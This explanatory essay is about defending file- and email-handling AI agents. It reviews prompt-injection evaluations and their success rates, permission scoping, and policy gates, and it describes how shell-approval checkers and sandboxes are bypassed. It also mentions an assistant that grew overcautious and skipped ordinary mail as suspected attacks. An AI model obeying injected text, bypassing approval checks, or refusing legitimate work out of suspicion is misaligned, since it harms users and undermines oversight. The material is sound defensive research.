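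*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) reported much lower rates. Anthropic paid a firm called Trajectory Labs to run the evaluation, which used 72 indirect-injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. In real use, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as leaked sensitive data or financial fraud. Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times, for 720 attempts per configuration. It compared Anthropic's Claude Code with OpenAI's coding assistant Codex and gave both the same connection to a browser.

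| Model and setting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode, where a classifier checks each tool call | 0 of 720 for each model |
| Anthropic's latest models without that safeguard | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review | 5.83%, or 42 of 720 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with full access | 19.03%, or 137 of 720 |

If "latest models" means the same three, 0.09% is about two successes in 2,160 attempts. The models resisted nearly every attack, so auto mode had only about two left to stop. The evaluation is therefore good evidence about the models but very little about what auto mode adds. Codex's Auto-review had far more attacks left to stop, and it cut the rate by about two-thirds.

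Trajectory Labs optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that doesn't appear in the results. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) took attacks that had succeeded in a public contest and reran them on other models. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the contest, worked 44% to 81% of the time on the others. Attacks that had beaten one of the weakest models never worked on Opus 4.5. If the same pattern holds here, attacks tuned on a strong Claude model might be unusually effective against GPT-5.6 Sol.

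The choice of Opus 4.7 has a less certain effect on Anthropic's own results. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks from a sibling model, Sonnet 4.5, transferred to Opus 4.5 better than attacks from any other company's models. If attacks do transfer better within a model family, the zeros are more impressive. But Anthropic may have trained its newer models against Opus 4.7's weaknesses. Either way, nobody adapted the attacks to any model in the table, so the evaluation measures how well these models withstand attacks designed for a different one.

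The comparison with Codex is also out of date, because OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review the week before Anthropic published. Anthropic notes that the new version could change the results. The shared browser connection also left out the safeguards in each company's own browser extension.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n, as with the monitor that lets 1% of forbidden requests through. For p = 0.0009 and n = 1,000, that is 1 − 0.9991^1000, or about 59%.

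| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | 0.9% | 8.6% | 59% |
| 0.4% | 3.9% | 33% | 98% |
| 5.83% | 45% | over 99% | over 99% |

The second row is included because of the zero results. A result of 0 in 720 doesn't establish a rate of zero, and *Beam Model Technical Report* gives the same caution about its own zeros. The usual upper bound is the highest true rate that would still produce no successes 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^720 = 0.05 gives p of about 0.4%. At that rate, which is possible even for a model with a perfect score, at least one of 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed.

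Even that bound assumes 720 independent attempts, but Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and a model that resists an attack once will often resist it again. If all ten runs of each scenario always had the same outcome, the evaluation would contain only 72 independent observations, and (1 − p)^72 = 0.05 would give a bound of about 4%. The right bound is probably between the two. Both account only for chance variation in a sample of attacks like these, so neither applies to new kinds of attack.

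Repeated attacks on a model can be far from independent. In a Gray Swan benchmark reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with a single attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If attempts were independent, the 4.7% rate would rise to 38% within ten attempts and 99% within 100. The actual rates are lower probably because some targets hold however often the attacker tries, while others fall early.

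The formula therefore overstates the danger in most scenarios and understates it in the weak ones. If both successes behind the 0.09% came from the same scenario, the success rate there would be 2 in 30. An attacker who tried that scenario a hundred times would almost certainly succeed at least once, while an attacker who used one of the other 71 scenarios might never succeed.

The contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed showed the same unevenness on a larger scale. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and success rates ran from 0.5% for Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants still got Opus 4.5 to perform 13 of the 37 harmful behaviours at least once. Successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of attacks. An older contest, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), had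 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, or about 3.4%. But for most models, a selected subset of those attacks had a success rate close to 100% within ten queries.

### Later results

Later tests confirm that the newest models are much harder to deceive. Schneier's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes a Gray Swan benchmark in which attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports, from Anthropic's own documentation, that no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Schneier accepts that defences are getting much better in specific cases but maintains that prompt injection cannot be prevented in general.

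These rates differ so much between tests that a designer can't take one and apply it to an assistant that deletes invoices. Sol's rate was 3.1% for a single attempt on Gray Swan's benchmark, 3.77% in OpenAI's tests and 19.03% in Trajectory Labs' evaluation with full access. VentureBeat reports that Shade succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts against Opus 4.8 in a coding environment without safeguards, but The Decoder gives only 5.5% for the same model after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's general benchmark.

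Two independent reports of successful attacks qualify the perfect scores in auto mode. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* reports a proof of concept in which injected text led to code execution in Claude Code's auto mode, including with Sonnet 5, and in Codex with Auto-review. In late August, Willison (2026) relayed security researcher Johann Rehberger's claim that an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode worked 80% of the time. Willison later agreed with a reader that it wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed malicious instructions from the website. It is still a failure, but an evaluation of prompt injection might not include it.

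### An inbox open to the public

The public test closest to the invoice job took place in February 2026. In *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, Irarrázaval (2026) describes giving an assistant an email address, posting the address on a popular technology forum and inviting people to extract a secret file. The assistant ran on Opus 4.6, and its instructions, about 15 lines long, forbade it to reveal the file or run commands in response to an email. About 1,600 people sent 4,000 emails in three days. Willison (2026) gives a later count of 6,000 attempts, and nobody got the secret.

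The 6,000 attempts would bound the success rate at about 0.05% if they were independent, but they all went to one assistant, which kept notes between emails. After around 500 emails, it noted that it was probably the subject of a security exercise, so the later emails tested an assistant that was already suspicious. It also began skipping messages as probable attacks, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. When somebody emailed to congratulate it on the forum ranking, it replied that the congratulations might be an attempt to build rapport. An assistant that treats ordinary mail as a possible attack would be hard to work with.

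Irarrázaval adds that most attackers sent single messages and got few replies to learn from, and he thinks a patient attacker with 20 exchanges would be more dangerous. His assistant also had an easier rule to follow, because it could refuse to disclose the file to anyone, whereas the invoice assistant has to work out which files to delete and which emails to send.

### Is a low rate enough for deleting files and sending email?

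A low success rate may be acceptable if each user receives few attacks. If a user gets one crafted email a week and the assistant obeys 0.09% of them, the chance that at least one attack succeeds in a year is about 4.6%. At 0.4%, the chance is about 19%. Public contests probably exaggerate the danger from any single message. Dziemian and colleagues let participants see the conversation and the exact action they had to cause, and regard their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. A stranger sending a crafted email doesn't know that the user is about to ask for a summary of invoices. People also accept imperfect protection elsewhere, such as spam filters, when the expected loss is small compared with the work saved.

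Even a low success rate can harm many people, because email costs almost nothing to send. If an attacker sent one crafted message to a million assistants and 0.09% of them obeyed, 900 people would lose files or have mail copied to an outsider. Attackers can also reuse an attack across models and tasks. In the contest, one template with only small changes worked on 21 of the 41 behaviours and on nine models. A published success rate describes the attacks that existed at the time of measurement, so the rate can rise later even if the assistant doesn't change.

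Successful attacks do more harm when an assistant can delete files and send email, because neither `unlink` nor a sent message can be reliably undone, and the user may not notice in time. Dziemian and colleagues usually counted an attack as successful only if the assistant's final answer gave no sign of it. In one scenario, a user asks for urgent emails, and a planted message gets the assistant to mark a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user sees a normal list and misses the deadline.

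The argument from expected loss is convincing when the worst result is small and repairable. If the assistant can only move files from Downloads to the trash, one successful attack a year takes a few minutes to fix, and a rate of 0.09% is acceptable. The argument is much less convincing for permanent deletion or for mail to any address, because one successful attack can do more harm than all the assistant's convenience was worth. Willison, who called for more independent confirmation of the Trajectory Labs result, concluded that he should work on keeping harmful tools and data away from the assistant. For the invoice job, that would mean limiting it to one folder and one recipient.

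## Permission scope: which files, which messages, for how long

An assistant confined to one folder and one recipient could still delete the wrong files in that folder, send that recipient fifty messages, or keep its access for months after its task ends. A designer has to define a permission's scope in five dimensions. Operation is what the assistant may do, such as read, move to the trash or send. Object is the file or message it may act on. Recipient is whoever receives any data the action sends. Quantity is how many times the assistant may act, and duration is how long the permission lasts.

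An action is in scope only if it meets all five limits of its grant. Suppose a grant allows a set of operations O, a set of objects X, a set of recipients R and at most n actions, and expires at time t. An action with operation o, object x and recipient r, arriving at time s, is in scope if o ∈ O, x ∈ X, r ∈ R, s ≤ t, and the assistant has taken fewer than n actions under the grant. The recipient test does not apply to actions that send nothing.

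One grant of this form is too blunt for the invoice job, which involves reading far more files than it deletes. A grant that put reading and deleting in O and the whole folder in X would allow 1,240 deletions. The job needs a separate grant for each operation:

| Operation | Object | Recipient | Quantity | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List and read | Files in Downloads | None | 1,240 files | Until the job ends |
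| Move to trash | The duplicates | None | 37 | Until the job ends |
| Look up an address | Dana's contact entry | None | 1 | Until found |
| Send | The summary | Dana's address | 1 message | Until sent |

### Access lists and capabilities

An operating system can store a permission with the object or with the program. An access-control list is stored with the object and specifies which accounts may use it and how. The owner, group and permission settings on a Unix file are a short access-control list.

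A program holds its own capabilities, the kind of reference Hardy wanted for Tymshare's compiler. Holding a capability is enough to use the object it refers to. The kernel doesn't check a list of permissions, so the capability must be unforgeable. A program without it cannot even request access. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, traces the idea to a 1966 paper by Dennis and Van Horn.

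Access lists and capability lists can record the same permissions. In a grid with a row for every program and a column for every file, each cell contains the permitted operations. An access list stores one column, and a capability list stores one row. The two methods differ in practice when the name of the file comes from text written by a stranger.

Suppose a stranger's email leads the model to write a tool call that deletes `/home/user/Invoices/0311.pdf`. With an access list, the kernel allows the deletion because it checks only the user's account.

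With a capability, the harness opens Downloads before the model reads anything and passes the open folder, called a handle, to a deletion tool that has no other access to files. The tool can look up names only inside that folder, so it can't reach Invoices even if the stranger supplies the path.

A simpler measure is to keep the path and have the harness check that it begins with `/home/user/Downloads/`. But `/home/user/Downloads/../Invoices/0311.pdf` also begins that way, and the two dots lead back out of the folder. A link inside Downloads can point to Invoices too. The harness can resolve the dots and links before checking, but another program may still swap a folder for a link between the check and the deletion. By default, Unix also lets a program combine a folder handle with a name such as `../Invoices`, which the kernel follows out of the folder. A handle therefore limits access to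 its folder only if the kernel or a sandbox blocks such names.

A language model can't hold a capability, because it can output any string. Noyan observes that classical capability systems trust a program to hold its own credentials and pass on weaker versions of them, and argues that an LLM agent must not be trusted to do this. The harness can keep the handle and give the model a label such as "folder 1", which has meaning only in the harness's table. If the stranger's email mentions folder 1, the label still refers only to the folder the user granted.

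A handle to the Downloads folder still lets the stranger choose files inside it. Handles to individual files would prevent that, but something must first determine which files need handles.

### Separate rights over files

Reading, writing, moving to the trash and permanently deleting carry different risks, so a designer would like to grant them separately. Unix permissions don't separate the last two. Moving a file to the trash and deleting it with `unlink` both require permission to change its folder, so a process that can put an invoice in the trash can also destroy it. Windows has a separate right to delete, but moving a file out of its folder requires that right too.

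A designer can let the assistant delete files in Downloads without letting it make other changes there by putting a small program between the assistant and the folder. The program has write permission on Downloads but offers only one operation, moving a given file to the trash. The assistant itself gets only read permission. This works only if a sandbox keeps the assistant from bypassing the program.

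Withholding permission to delete files does little good if the assistant can still overwrite them. It could replace every invoice with an empty file of the same name, and the trash would contain nothing to restore. The invoice job requires no changes to existing files, so the assistant doesn't need permission to make them. It could write the summary in the email or in a new file in its own folder.

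Read access doesn't let an assistant destroy anything, but it exposes the model to untrusted content and gives it material to leak if it can also send email. A designer can grant broader read access when the assistant can send only to fixed recipients.

### What mail permissions cover

Mail providers offer apps a fixed menu of permissions. OAuth calls each item a scope, although most of them specify little beyond the operation.

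Google lists separate Gmail scopes for viewing messages, viewing only their labels and headers, and sending. The `gmail.modify` scope allows an app to read, compose and send messages, but not to delete them immediately and permanently, bypassing the trash. Only the full-access scope allows that, according to EmailEngine's *Gmail API Scopes Reference*. *Google Workspace · OAuth* describes the `gmail.compose` scope as covering sending as well as managing drafts.

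Microsoft's equivalent permissions are part of Graph, the interface through which apps reach Outlook mail and other Microsoft services. An unofficial directory of Graph permissions lists two, *Mail.ReadWrite.Shared* and *Mail-Advanced.ReadWrite*, that let an app create, read, update and delete mail but not send it. The advanced one also lets an app change the contents of messages that are no longer drafts, and it requires an administrator's consent.

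| Permission | Read | Draft | Send | Delete permanently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `gmail.metadata` | Labels and headers only | No | No | No |
| `gmail.readonly` | Yes | No | No | No |
| `gmail.send` | No | No | Yes | No |
| `gmail.compose` | Drafts only | Yes | Yes | No |
| `gmail.modify` | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, trash only |
| Gmail full access | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Graph `Mail.Read` | Yes | No | No | No |
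| Graph `Mail.ReadWrite.Shared` | Yes | Yes | No | Deletion allowed, with no stated limit to the trash |
| Graph `Mail.Send` | No | No | Yes | No |

Graph and Gmail permissions differ on drafts. A Graph app can have permission to write a draft without permission to send it, so the assistant could prepare the summary and leave the user to press Send. However, the permission that allows drafts also lets the app delete the user's existing mail. Every Gmail scope in the table that allows drafting also allows sending, so a designer who wants a Gmail assistant to write drafts but not send them has to enforce that limit in the harness.

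Google's and Microsoft's permissions specify what an app may do with mail and, in some cases, whose mailbox it may use, but they don't limit whom it may write to. A rule that the assistant may email only Dana therefore has to come from software that holds the token and offers the model a narrower operation, such as "send this text to Dana". That software has to check the addresses it gives the mail server for delivery, since these can differ from the ones the message displays. It also needs a safer way to find Dana's address than matching a sender's display name, because a stranger can use the name Dana.

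For the invoice job on Gmail, `gmail.metadata` and `gmail.send` would probably be enough. The assistant could find Dana's address in message headers and send the summary without reading the body of the stranger's email. The subject line is also a header, though, so the stranger could still put a short instruction there.

The way an assistant connects to a mailbox can undo such a narrow grant. Google's *Restricted Scopes* specifies that any use of IMAP, SMTP or POP3, the older standard protocols for mail programs, falls under the full-access scope. An assistant that connects through those protocols gets permission to delete all mail permanently, even if it only ever sends one summary.

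Google's restricted scopes, which get its strictest review, include `gmail.readonly` and even `gmail.metadata` but not `gmail.send`. This makes sense for protecting the contents of a mailbox, but it is less helpful for an assistant that can read 84,000 files, because the assistant could email those files out.

Graph also separates delegated permissions, which an app uses on behalf of a signed-in user, from application permissions, which it uses under its own identity. Microsoft says a delegated `Mail.Read` permission covers only the signed-in user's data. Microsoft's *Send Outlook messages from another user* warns that an app with its own application token can send mail as any user once an administrator has consented to `Mail.Send`. An assistant that works for one person does not need permission to send mail as any user.

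The effects of a permission can last after it expires. For example, the `gmail.settings.basic` scope lets an app create mail filters. An assistant that held this scope for one minute could add a filter that sends all of Dana's future replies to the trash, and the filter would keep working after the token expired.

### Three grants for the invoice job

The user could authorise the job in at least three ways. A whole-account grant lets the assistant perform any operation on all 84,000 files and gives it a mail token that works for any recipient. A folder grant gives it full control of the 1,240 files in Downloads and the same mail token. A task grant lets it read Downloads, move the 37 duplicates to the trash and send one message to Dana.

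| Harm | Whole account | Folder | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing the Invoices folder | Possible | Blocked | Blocked |
| Permanently deleting all of Downloads | Possible | Possible | Blocked |
| Deleting 200 old installers from Downloads | Possible | Possible | Blocked |
| Copying the summary to the outside address | Possible | Possible | Blocked |
| Emailing a tax return to a stranger | Possible | Only if it is in Downloads | Blocked |
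| Telling Dana something private from another file in Downloads | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Sending Dana a false total | Possible | Possible | Possible |

The folder grant blocks access to 98.5% of the user's files and stops the stranger's first request, to clear the Invoices folder. It doesn't stop the second, because it doesn't restrict who receives mail. The task grant stops both requests, as well as the overeager deletion of installers, which involves no attacker.

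Limiting permissions doesn't prevent the last two harms because they use exactly the permissions the job needs. The assistant sends one message to the right recipient, and only the contents are wrong. A scope narrow enough to block that message would also stop the assistant from sending the summary.

The task grant also blocks the most actions that the user would want. Suppose the user considers a second scan of the same paper invoice a duplicate. The folder grant lets the assistant delete it, but a task grant limited to byte-identical copies doesn't.

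### Who writes the policy for a task

Whoever writes the task grant must know what the task requires. The user could write it, but few people would fill in five dimensions to save a few minutes of tidying. An administrator can set limits for a role, such as accounts staff, but can't foresee each request.

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) formally define the ideal in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*. For a user's query q, T_q is the minimal set of actions, including their arguments, needed to resolve it. An assistant that takes an action outside T_q has escalated its privileges. The definition assumes that an oracle supplies T_q, which they acknowledge is often not known in advance. They also assume that an assistant oversteps only when an adversary's input prompts it to, so their threat model leaves out the 200 installers.

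Software can approximate T_q from the user's request, provided that it works in the right order:

1. The harness gives the user's sentence, and nothing from outside, to a policy writer, which may be a language model or a smaller classifier.
2. The harness stores the resulting policy where the main model can't change it.
3. The main model reads files and mail and proposes actions.
4. Ordinary code compares each proposed action with the policy.

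If the harness wrote the policy after the third step, the stranger's email could influence it. Keeping outside text out of the first step takes some care. Even a listing of the user's Downloads folder includes many file names that websites and correspondents chose, and a file name can contain an instruction.

The policy writer doesn't yet have a list of the 37 duplicate files, so it can instead write a rule that lets the assistant move a file in Downloads to the trash only if an identical copy remains there. Code can compare the two files byte for byte just before each move. Even if the stranger's text determined which files were moved, the user would lose only surplus copies.

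Tsai and Bagdasarian's Conseca (2025) uses contextual policies, which are fitted to the situation at hand. As Noyan describes it, Conseca generates a policy whenever the assistant tries an action and checks the action against it. Noyan prefers to predict all the permissions from the task description at the start, because a compromised assistant can't influence that prediction later. Writing policies during the task is more flexible, but the designer then has to control what the policy writer sees at every step.

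Ji and colleagues group Conseca with Progent, another system that enforces security policies with deterministic checks instead of relying on a model to recognise attacks. They criticize most systems in this group for focusing on simple indirect injections and on single interactions between an assistant and a tool. They were presenting a rival system, but their criticism applies to the invoice job, where reading a private file and sending Dana a message can each be in scope even if the two actions together disclose the file.

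Deterministic checks don't help if the policy writer misreads "duplicate invoices" as "old invoices", because ordinary code will enforce the misreading perfectly.

### How well a classifier predicts a task's permissions

In September 2026, Noyan measured how accurately software can choose permissions from a request. The test used 600 synthetic office requests based on the written policy of a fictional company with six departments. Each request had a label listing the minimum permissions it needed, out of 15 types such as reading a database or sending external email.

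Noyan's system grants a permission only if it passes three checks. The permission must fall within a role ceiling, which contains everything a department might ever need. A classifier that reads the task description must also predict that the task needs it. Finally, a few fixed rules remove one permission from certain dangerous pairs, such as reading an uploaded file and making web requests. The classifier was RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Noyan trained it on 500 of the requests and tested it on the other 100.

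To measure the benefit, Noyan weighted each of the 15 permissions 1, 2 or 3 by risk, for a total of 31 points. On average, the role ceiling alone removed 27.9% of those points, the classifier alone removed 84.2%, and the two together removed 84.4%. Adding the fixed rules did not increase the reduction.

These percentages are easy to misread because a system that granted nothing would score 100%. The classifier left about 4.9 of the 31 points in place, and only 0.53 of those were unnecessary. The tasks therefore needed at least 4.4 points on average. Even a perfect classifier would have removed no more than about 86%, so this one has almost no room to improve on this measure.

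With the role ceiling and the classifier together, 23% of the 100 test requests lacked at least one permission they needed (95% interval: about 16% to 32%). The small gain from adding the role ceiling came from two tasks that lost a permission they needed. Before the experiments, Noyan had decided that deployment would require fewer than 10% of tasks to lack a needed permission and precision to be at least 0.90. Precision here is the share of granted permissions that tasks needed, averaged over the permission types. No configuration met both conditions.

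Noyan also tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general-purpose model, with six examples and the same confidence thresholds. It withheld a needed permission in 11% of tasks, compared with 21% for RoBERTa-large, but granted an unnecessary one in 42%, compared with 23%. Vendors will probably feel more pressure to fix missing permissions, because a missing permission annoys the user immediately, while an unnecessary one does no visible harm until an attack or a mistake uses it.

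Noyan also examined what would happen if an attacker bypassed the classifier, leaving only the role ceiling and the fixed rules. The rules then cut between 11.5% and 13.6% of the weighted permissions in three departments, but they blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. In the data department, 28 of 90 tasks lost the ability to make web requests because the department was also allowed to read uploaded files, though none of those tasks needed both. Noyan proposes, but did not test, applying the rule only when a task uses both permissions, which would avoid nearly all such refusals.

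The numbers come from harmless requests only, so they don't measure resistance to attack. Noyan expects the classifier to grant too much access if an attacker alters the task description. The training and test requests also came from the same six departments, so the classifier may have learned those departments' habits.

The permission types are also limiting because they specify operations but little about objects, recipients or quantities. For the invoice job, even a perfect prediction would include permission to email Dana or anyone else in the same broad class of recipients. Noyan reaches a similar conclusion about databases. Permission to read a database accounted for a quarter of all unnecessary grants, and Noyan attributes much of the remaining error to categories that group safe and dangerous uses together.

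One experiment supports handling recipients separately. Noyan replaced the classifier with a fixed list of allowed cases for decisions about external email. Precision rose from 0.915 to 0.940, and the share of tasks lacking a permission they needed fell from 21% to 18%. This was only a proof of concept, but a list of approved addresses is also much easier to check than a classifier.

### Needs that emerge midway

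A policy written at the start can't cover needs that nobody foresaw. Suppose the assistant finds six invoices in Downloads that have no duplicates there, but their names suggest that copies exist in the Invoices folder. The user may well regard those six as duplicates. To check for copies, the assistant has to read the Invoices folder, which it doesn't have permission to do.

The harness can't safely grant more access just because the model requests it. The model may already have read a stranger's email that mentions the requested folder, and a request caused by injected instructions can look identical to one the user's task requires. A reasonable rule is that material the assistant reads may narrow its permissions but never widen them. Only the user or a provision in the original policy can then widen access.

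Such a provision could treat reading and deleting differently. Extra reading carries fairly little risk here, because only Dana can receive a message and the worst likely result is an indiscreet summary. A policy could therefore allow read access to a few neighbouring folders from the start, but the assistant should have to ask before deleting anything in Invoices.

Christodorescu and colleagues examine a similar problem with an assistant that operates a web browser. A programmer asks it to post a comment saying that the work is done on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing software projects. The right policy lets the assistant open that issue and write in its comment box, but gives it no other access to GitLab or the programmer's browser session. The programmer then asks for a summary of the same issue.

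The second request needs different permissions, but the assistant's context may now contain text that other people wrote on the issue page. Christodorescu and colleagues consider resetting the context and predicting a new policy. This is secure, but the assistant forgets what it was doing. They leave open how to change the policy safely while untrusted text remains in the context, and they call for policy languages that let software determine how each addition changes the assistant's overall privileges.

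The harness can keep the main model's context but show the policy writer only the programmer's own two sentences. "Summarize issue 745 for me" is enough for the policy writer to grant read access to that one issue. The harness should also withdraw permission to comment once the assistant has posted the first comment. Otherwise, text on the issue page could get the assistant to post another when it is supposed to be summarising.

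This answer fails if the programmer writes "now do the same for the one it depends on". The number of that other issue appears only on the page, among text the programmer didn't write. A policy writer can't tell which issue to open without reading the page, and reading it exposes the policy writer to whatever else the page contains. A designer might allow the assistant to read one more issue in the same project because the risk is small, but commenting on an issue that a stranger's text selected is riskier.

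Vague requests cause the same difficulty from the start. The user in the Comet demonstration asked the assistant to complete all recent organisation tasks in the mailbox, and no policy writer could derive a useful list of permitted deletions from that request. The writer would have to let the assistant delete anything in the Drive, or let it only read files and return with a list of proposed deletions.

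### Folder consent and task-scoped permissions in current products

Windows 11 offers a coarser kind of scope. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes a preview feature, off by default, that gives each AI agent its own account on the computer. This improves on ambient authority because the agent no longer inherits access to everything in the user's profile, and its access appears in each folder's access-control settings.

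On Windows 11, an agent that needs the user's files can request access to six folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. The user can always allow access, be asked every time, or never allow it. Each choice applies to one agent and covers all six folders. The options listed in Windows Latest's *Windows 11 AI ask consent to access personal files* (2025) also indicate this. Read and write access are granted together.

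To give the agent access to Downloads for the invoice job, the user would also have to give it access to Documents and Pictures. If the Invoices folder is inside Documents, that grant would cover the stranger's request to clear it. Choosing to be asked every time limits how long a consent lasts, but each consent still covers the same folders. On the same page, Microsoft lists the principle that agent privileges should be "granular, specific and time bound", and it promises more granular controls before general release.

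macOS lets users switch an app's access to the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders on or off individually, according to *AI agents take over PCs built for humans, forcing operating system rethink* (Shivam, 2026). But it also has Full Disk Access, a single permission that gives an app access to practically everything, including data from Mail and Messages. This permission exists for programs such as backup software, and some desktop agents now ask for it. Apple has announced that users will have to take more explicit action before granting it, but has not given a date.

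On October 19, 2026, Microsoft announced enterprise controls that include task-based limits on AI agents, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft expands Project Perception to monitor, contain rogue AI agents inside enterprises*. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray* reports that these limits, called Dynamic Permissions, give an agent only the authority an approved task needs, for as long as the task needs it. Company policy sets an outer limit, and the agent can't obtain authority that its user lacks. Clubic's *Pour limiter les dérapages, Microsoft veut surveiller les agents IA en continu* adds that an agent starts with no standing permission.

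This is much closer to the task grant than the Windows folder consent is, at least in which operations it allows and for how long. How well it works will depend on how accurately it identifies what a task needs, and Help Net Security reports no error rates. Noyan's results suggest that such systems will struggle with this, because each permission they wrongly withhold interrupts somebody's work.

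Microsoft pairs Dynamic Permissions with continuous monitoring because an agent with suitable access can still encounter a malicious instruction in a document. Help Net Security gives the example of an expense-processing agent that reads something suspicious and then attempts an unrelated action. The system could revoke the agent's permission to approve expenses but still let it review them. However, an attacker who wanted a forged claim approved wouldn't need the agent to do anything unrelated to expenses.

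## The interface between language and system calls

A grant that covers 37 files and one message is useful only if software can check whether a proposed action falls within it. The policy gate makes this check. It is deterministic code outside the model that allows each proposed action, refuses it, or refers it to somebody else for a decision. How much the gate can determine about an action depends mainly on how the model has to express it.

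An assistant could delete `invoice-0412 (1).pdf` through any of four interfaces. It could write a shell command, which the gate receives as a single string. It could name a program and list its arguments separately, and the harness would start the program without a shell. It could fill in a structured action, which is a typed record of the operation, the exact target and any arguments. Or it could use the file manager by choosing where to click on a screenshot.

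| Interface | What the gate receives | What the gate can establish | What it can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell string | `rm invoice-*.pdf` | The text of the command | Which files the shell will pass to `rm` |
| Program with separated arguments | `rm`, `--`, `invoice-0412 (1).pdf` | Which program will start, and the exact strings it will get | What the program will do with each string, unless the gate has rules for that program |
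| Structured action | Operation: move to trash. Folder: folder 1. Name: `invoice-0412 (1).pdf` | The operation, the object and the running total | Whether the user would call this file a duplicate |
| Clicks | Click at 412, 306 | A position on the screen | What is under the pointer when the click lands |

With a shell string, the gate has to check the text before the shell interprets it. The shell expands `invoice-*.pdf` into a list of matching files only when the command runs, and the list depends on what the current folder contains at that moment.

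Separated arguments remove this uncertainty because the harness passes the list directly to the kernel in `execve`, the system call that starts a program, so no shell expands patterns or splits names at spaces. But the gate still has to interpret the arguments for each program, because some programs read every file they are given and others write to the second one.

A small piece of the designer's own code carries out a structured action, so the gate's check doesn't depend on how an outside program will interpret the arguments.

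### The semantic gap

The user's rule concerns duplicate invoices, but the kernel handles file names. Security researchers call this kind of mismatch a semantic gap, meaning that the rule is written in different concepts from those available where software can enforce it. *Trust Boundary Semantic Gaps* (2026) gives the classic case, a monitor that observes a virtual machine from outside. The monitor's rules concern the files and processes inside the machine, but it can read only raw machine state, such as bytes in memory.

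Conventional systems narrow the gap with layers. The kernel restricts which folders a browser may write to, and the browser, which works with websites as well as files, controls which cookies go to which site. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that AI agents lack such layers. Their tools range from single commands to full shells, web services and graphical interfaces, and a rule about deletion must cover all of them to achieve complete mediation.

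Checks on tool calls and checks on system calls each miss something. According to *AgentKernel* (2026), a check on the meaning of a tool call can fail because the tool may start another program that does something else. A check on system calls would catch that program but, like the kernel's check on `unlink`, has no information about whose text led to the call. *AgentKernel* proposes using both. Before a tool starts, software works out from the task which system calls the tool should need and installs that list in the kernel.

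The gap between language and system calls is widest for clicks. Christodorescu and colleagues consider rules about clicks and keystrokes brittle and point to *ceLLMate* (2025), which enforces its rules on HTTP requests, the messages a browser sends to a website. Whatever the assistant clicks on, deleting a stored email has to send a delete request, and a rule can refer to that request. However, website developers must supply a map from requests to actions. The method also covers only browsers, since a click in a desktop file manager need not send an HTTP request.

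### When the checker and the shell disagree

Most coding assistants use the shell string, and their gates try to interpret it. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) tested eight of these assistants. In each one, a checker parses the command and compares it with the user's rules. If the checker approves, the harness hands the original text to a shell, which parses it again. Li ran the vendors' own checkers and compared their decisions with what the Bash shell did in an isolated container. Li counted an approval as a violation only if the command had an effect the rules prohibited.

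Li found that checking and execution diverged in three places, the first of which was parsing. Two assistants shared a faulty parsing library that could treat a second command as part of the first one's arguments. When this happened, the checker did not detect the second command and so never applied the rules against it.

The second problem was with commands' arguments. Li collected 55 cases in which programs normally used to inspect files wrote a file or started another program through their own documented features. The eight checkers parsed the commands identically to the shell, yet each allowed between 9 and 47 of the 55. The third problem was with confinement. In OpenAI's Codex CLI, a command that matched an allow rule also ran without the read-only sandbox the user had selected. That sandbox prevented lasting changes in all 55 cases when Li tested it alone, but the allow rules switched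 it off in 39 of them.

Li also ran the eight products with two frontier models, and forbidden effects occurred in every combination. The prompts asked directly for the test commands, so these trials show that the failures are possible but not how often they would happen in ordinary use. As evidence of a wider pattern, Li counted 171 public security advisories about bypassed shell approvals between July 2025 and October 2026, 113 of them about a single open-source agent, OpenClaw.

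Li's remedy, ShellPlan, parses a command once, checks the result and executes that same result through `execve`, without a shell. Converting shell strings into separate arguments in this way solves the first problem but not the second. An early version with no rules for individual programs still allowed 32 of the 55 argument cases. Li then wrote specifications for about 20 programs, listing the options each may receive and, where it mattered, how many file names. With these, ShellPlan allowed none of 4,174 attack cases, although Li built both the defence and most of the tests.

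ShellPlan refused 12 of 161 harmless read-only commands. Six frontier models completed all 36 standard development tasks despite such refusals, but four smaller models completed only 18 of 40 harmless tasks, compared with 33 without a gate. In one set of recorded sessions, ShellPlan allowed none of the 108 read-only steps because every command began by changing folders, which ShellPlan doesn't support.

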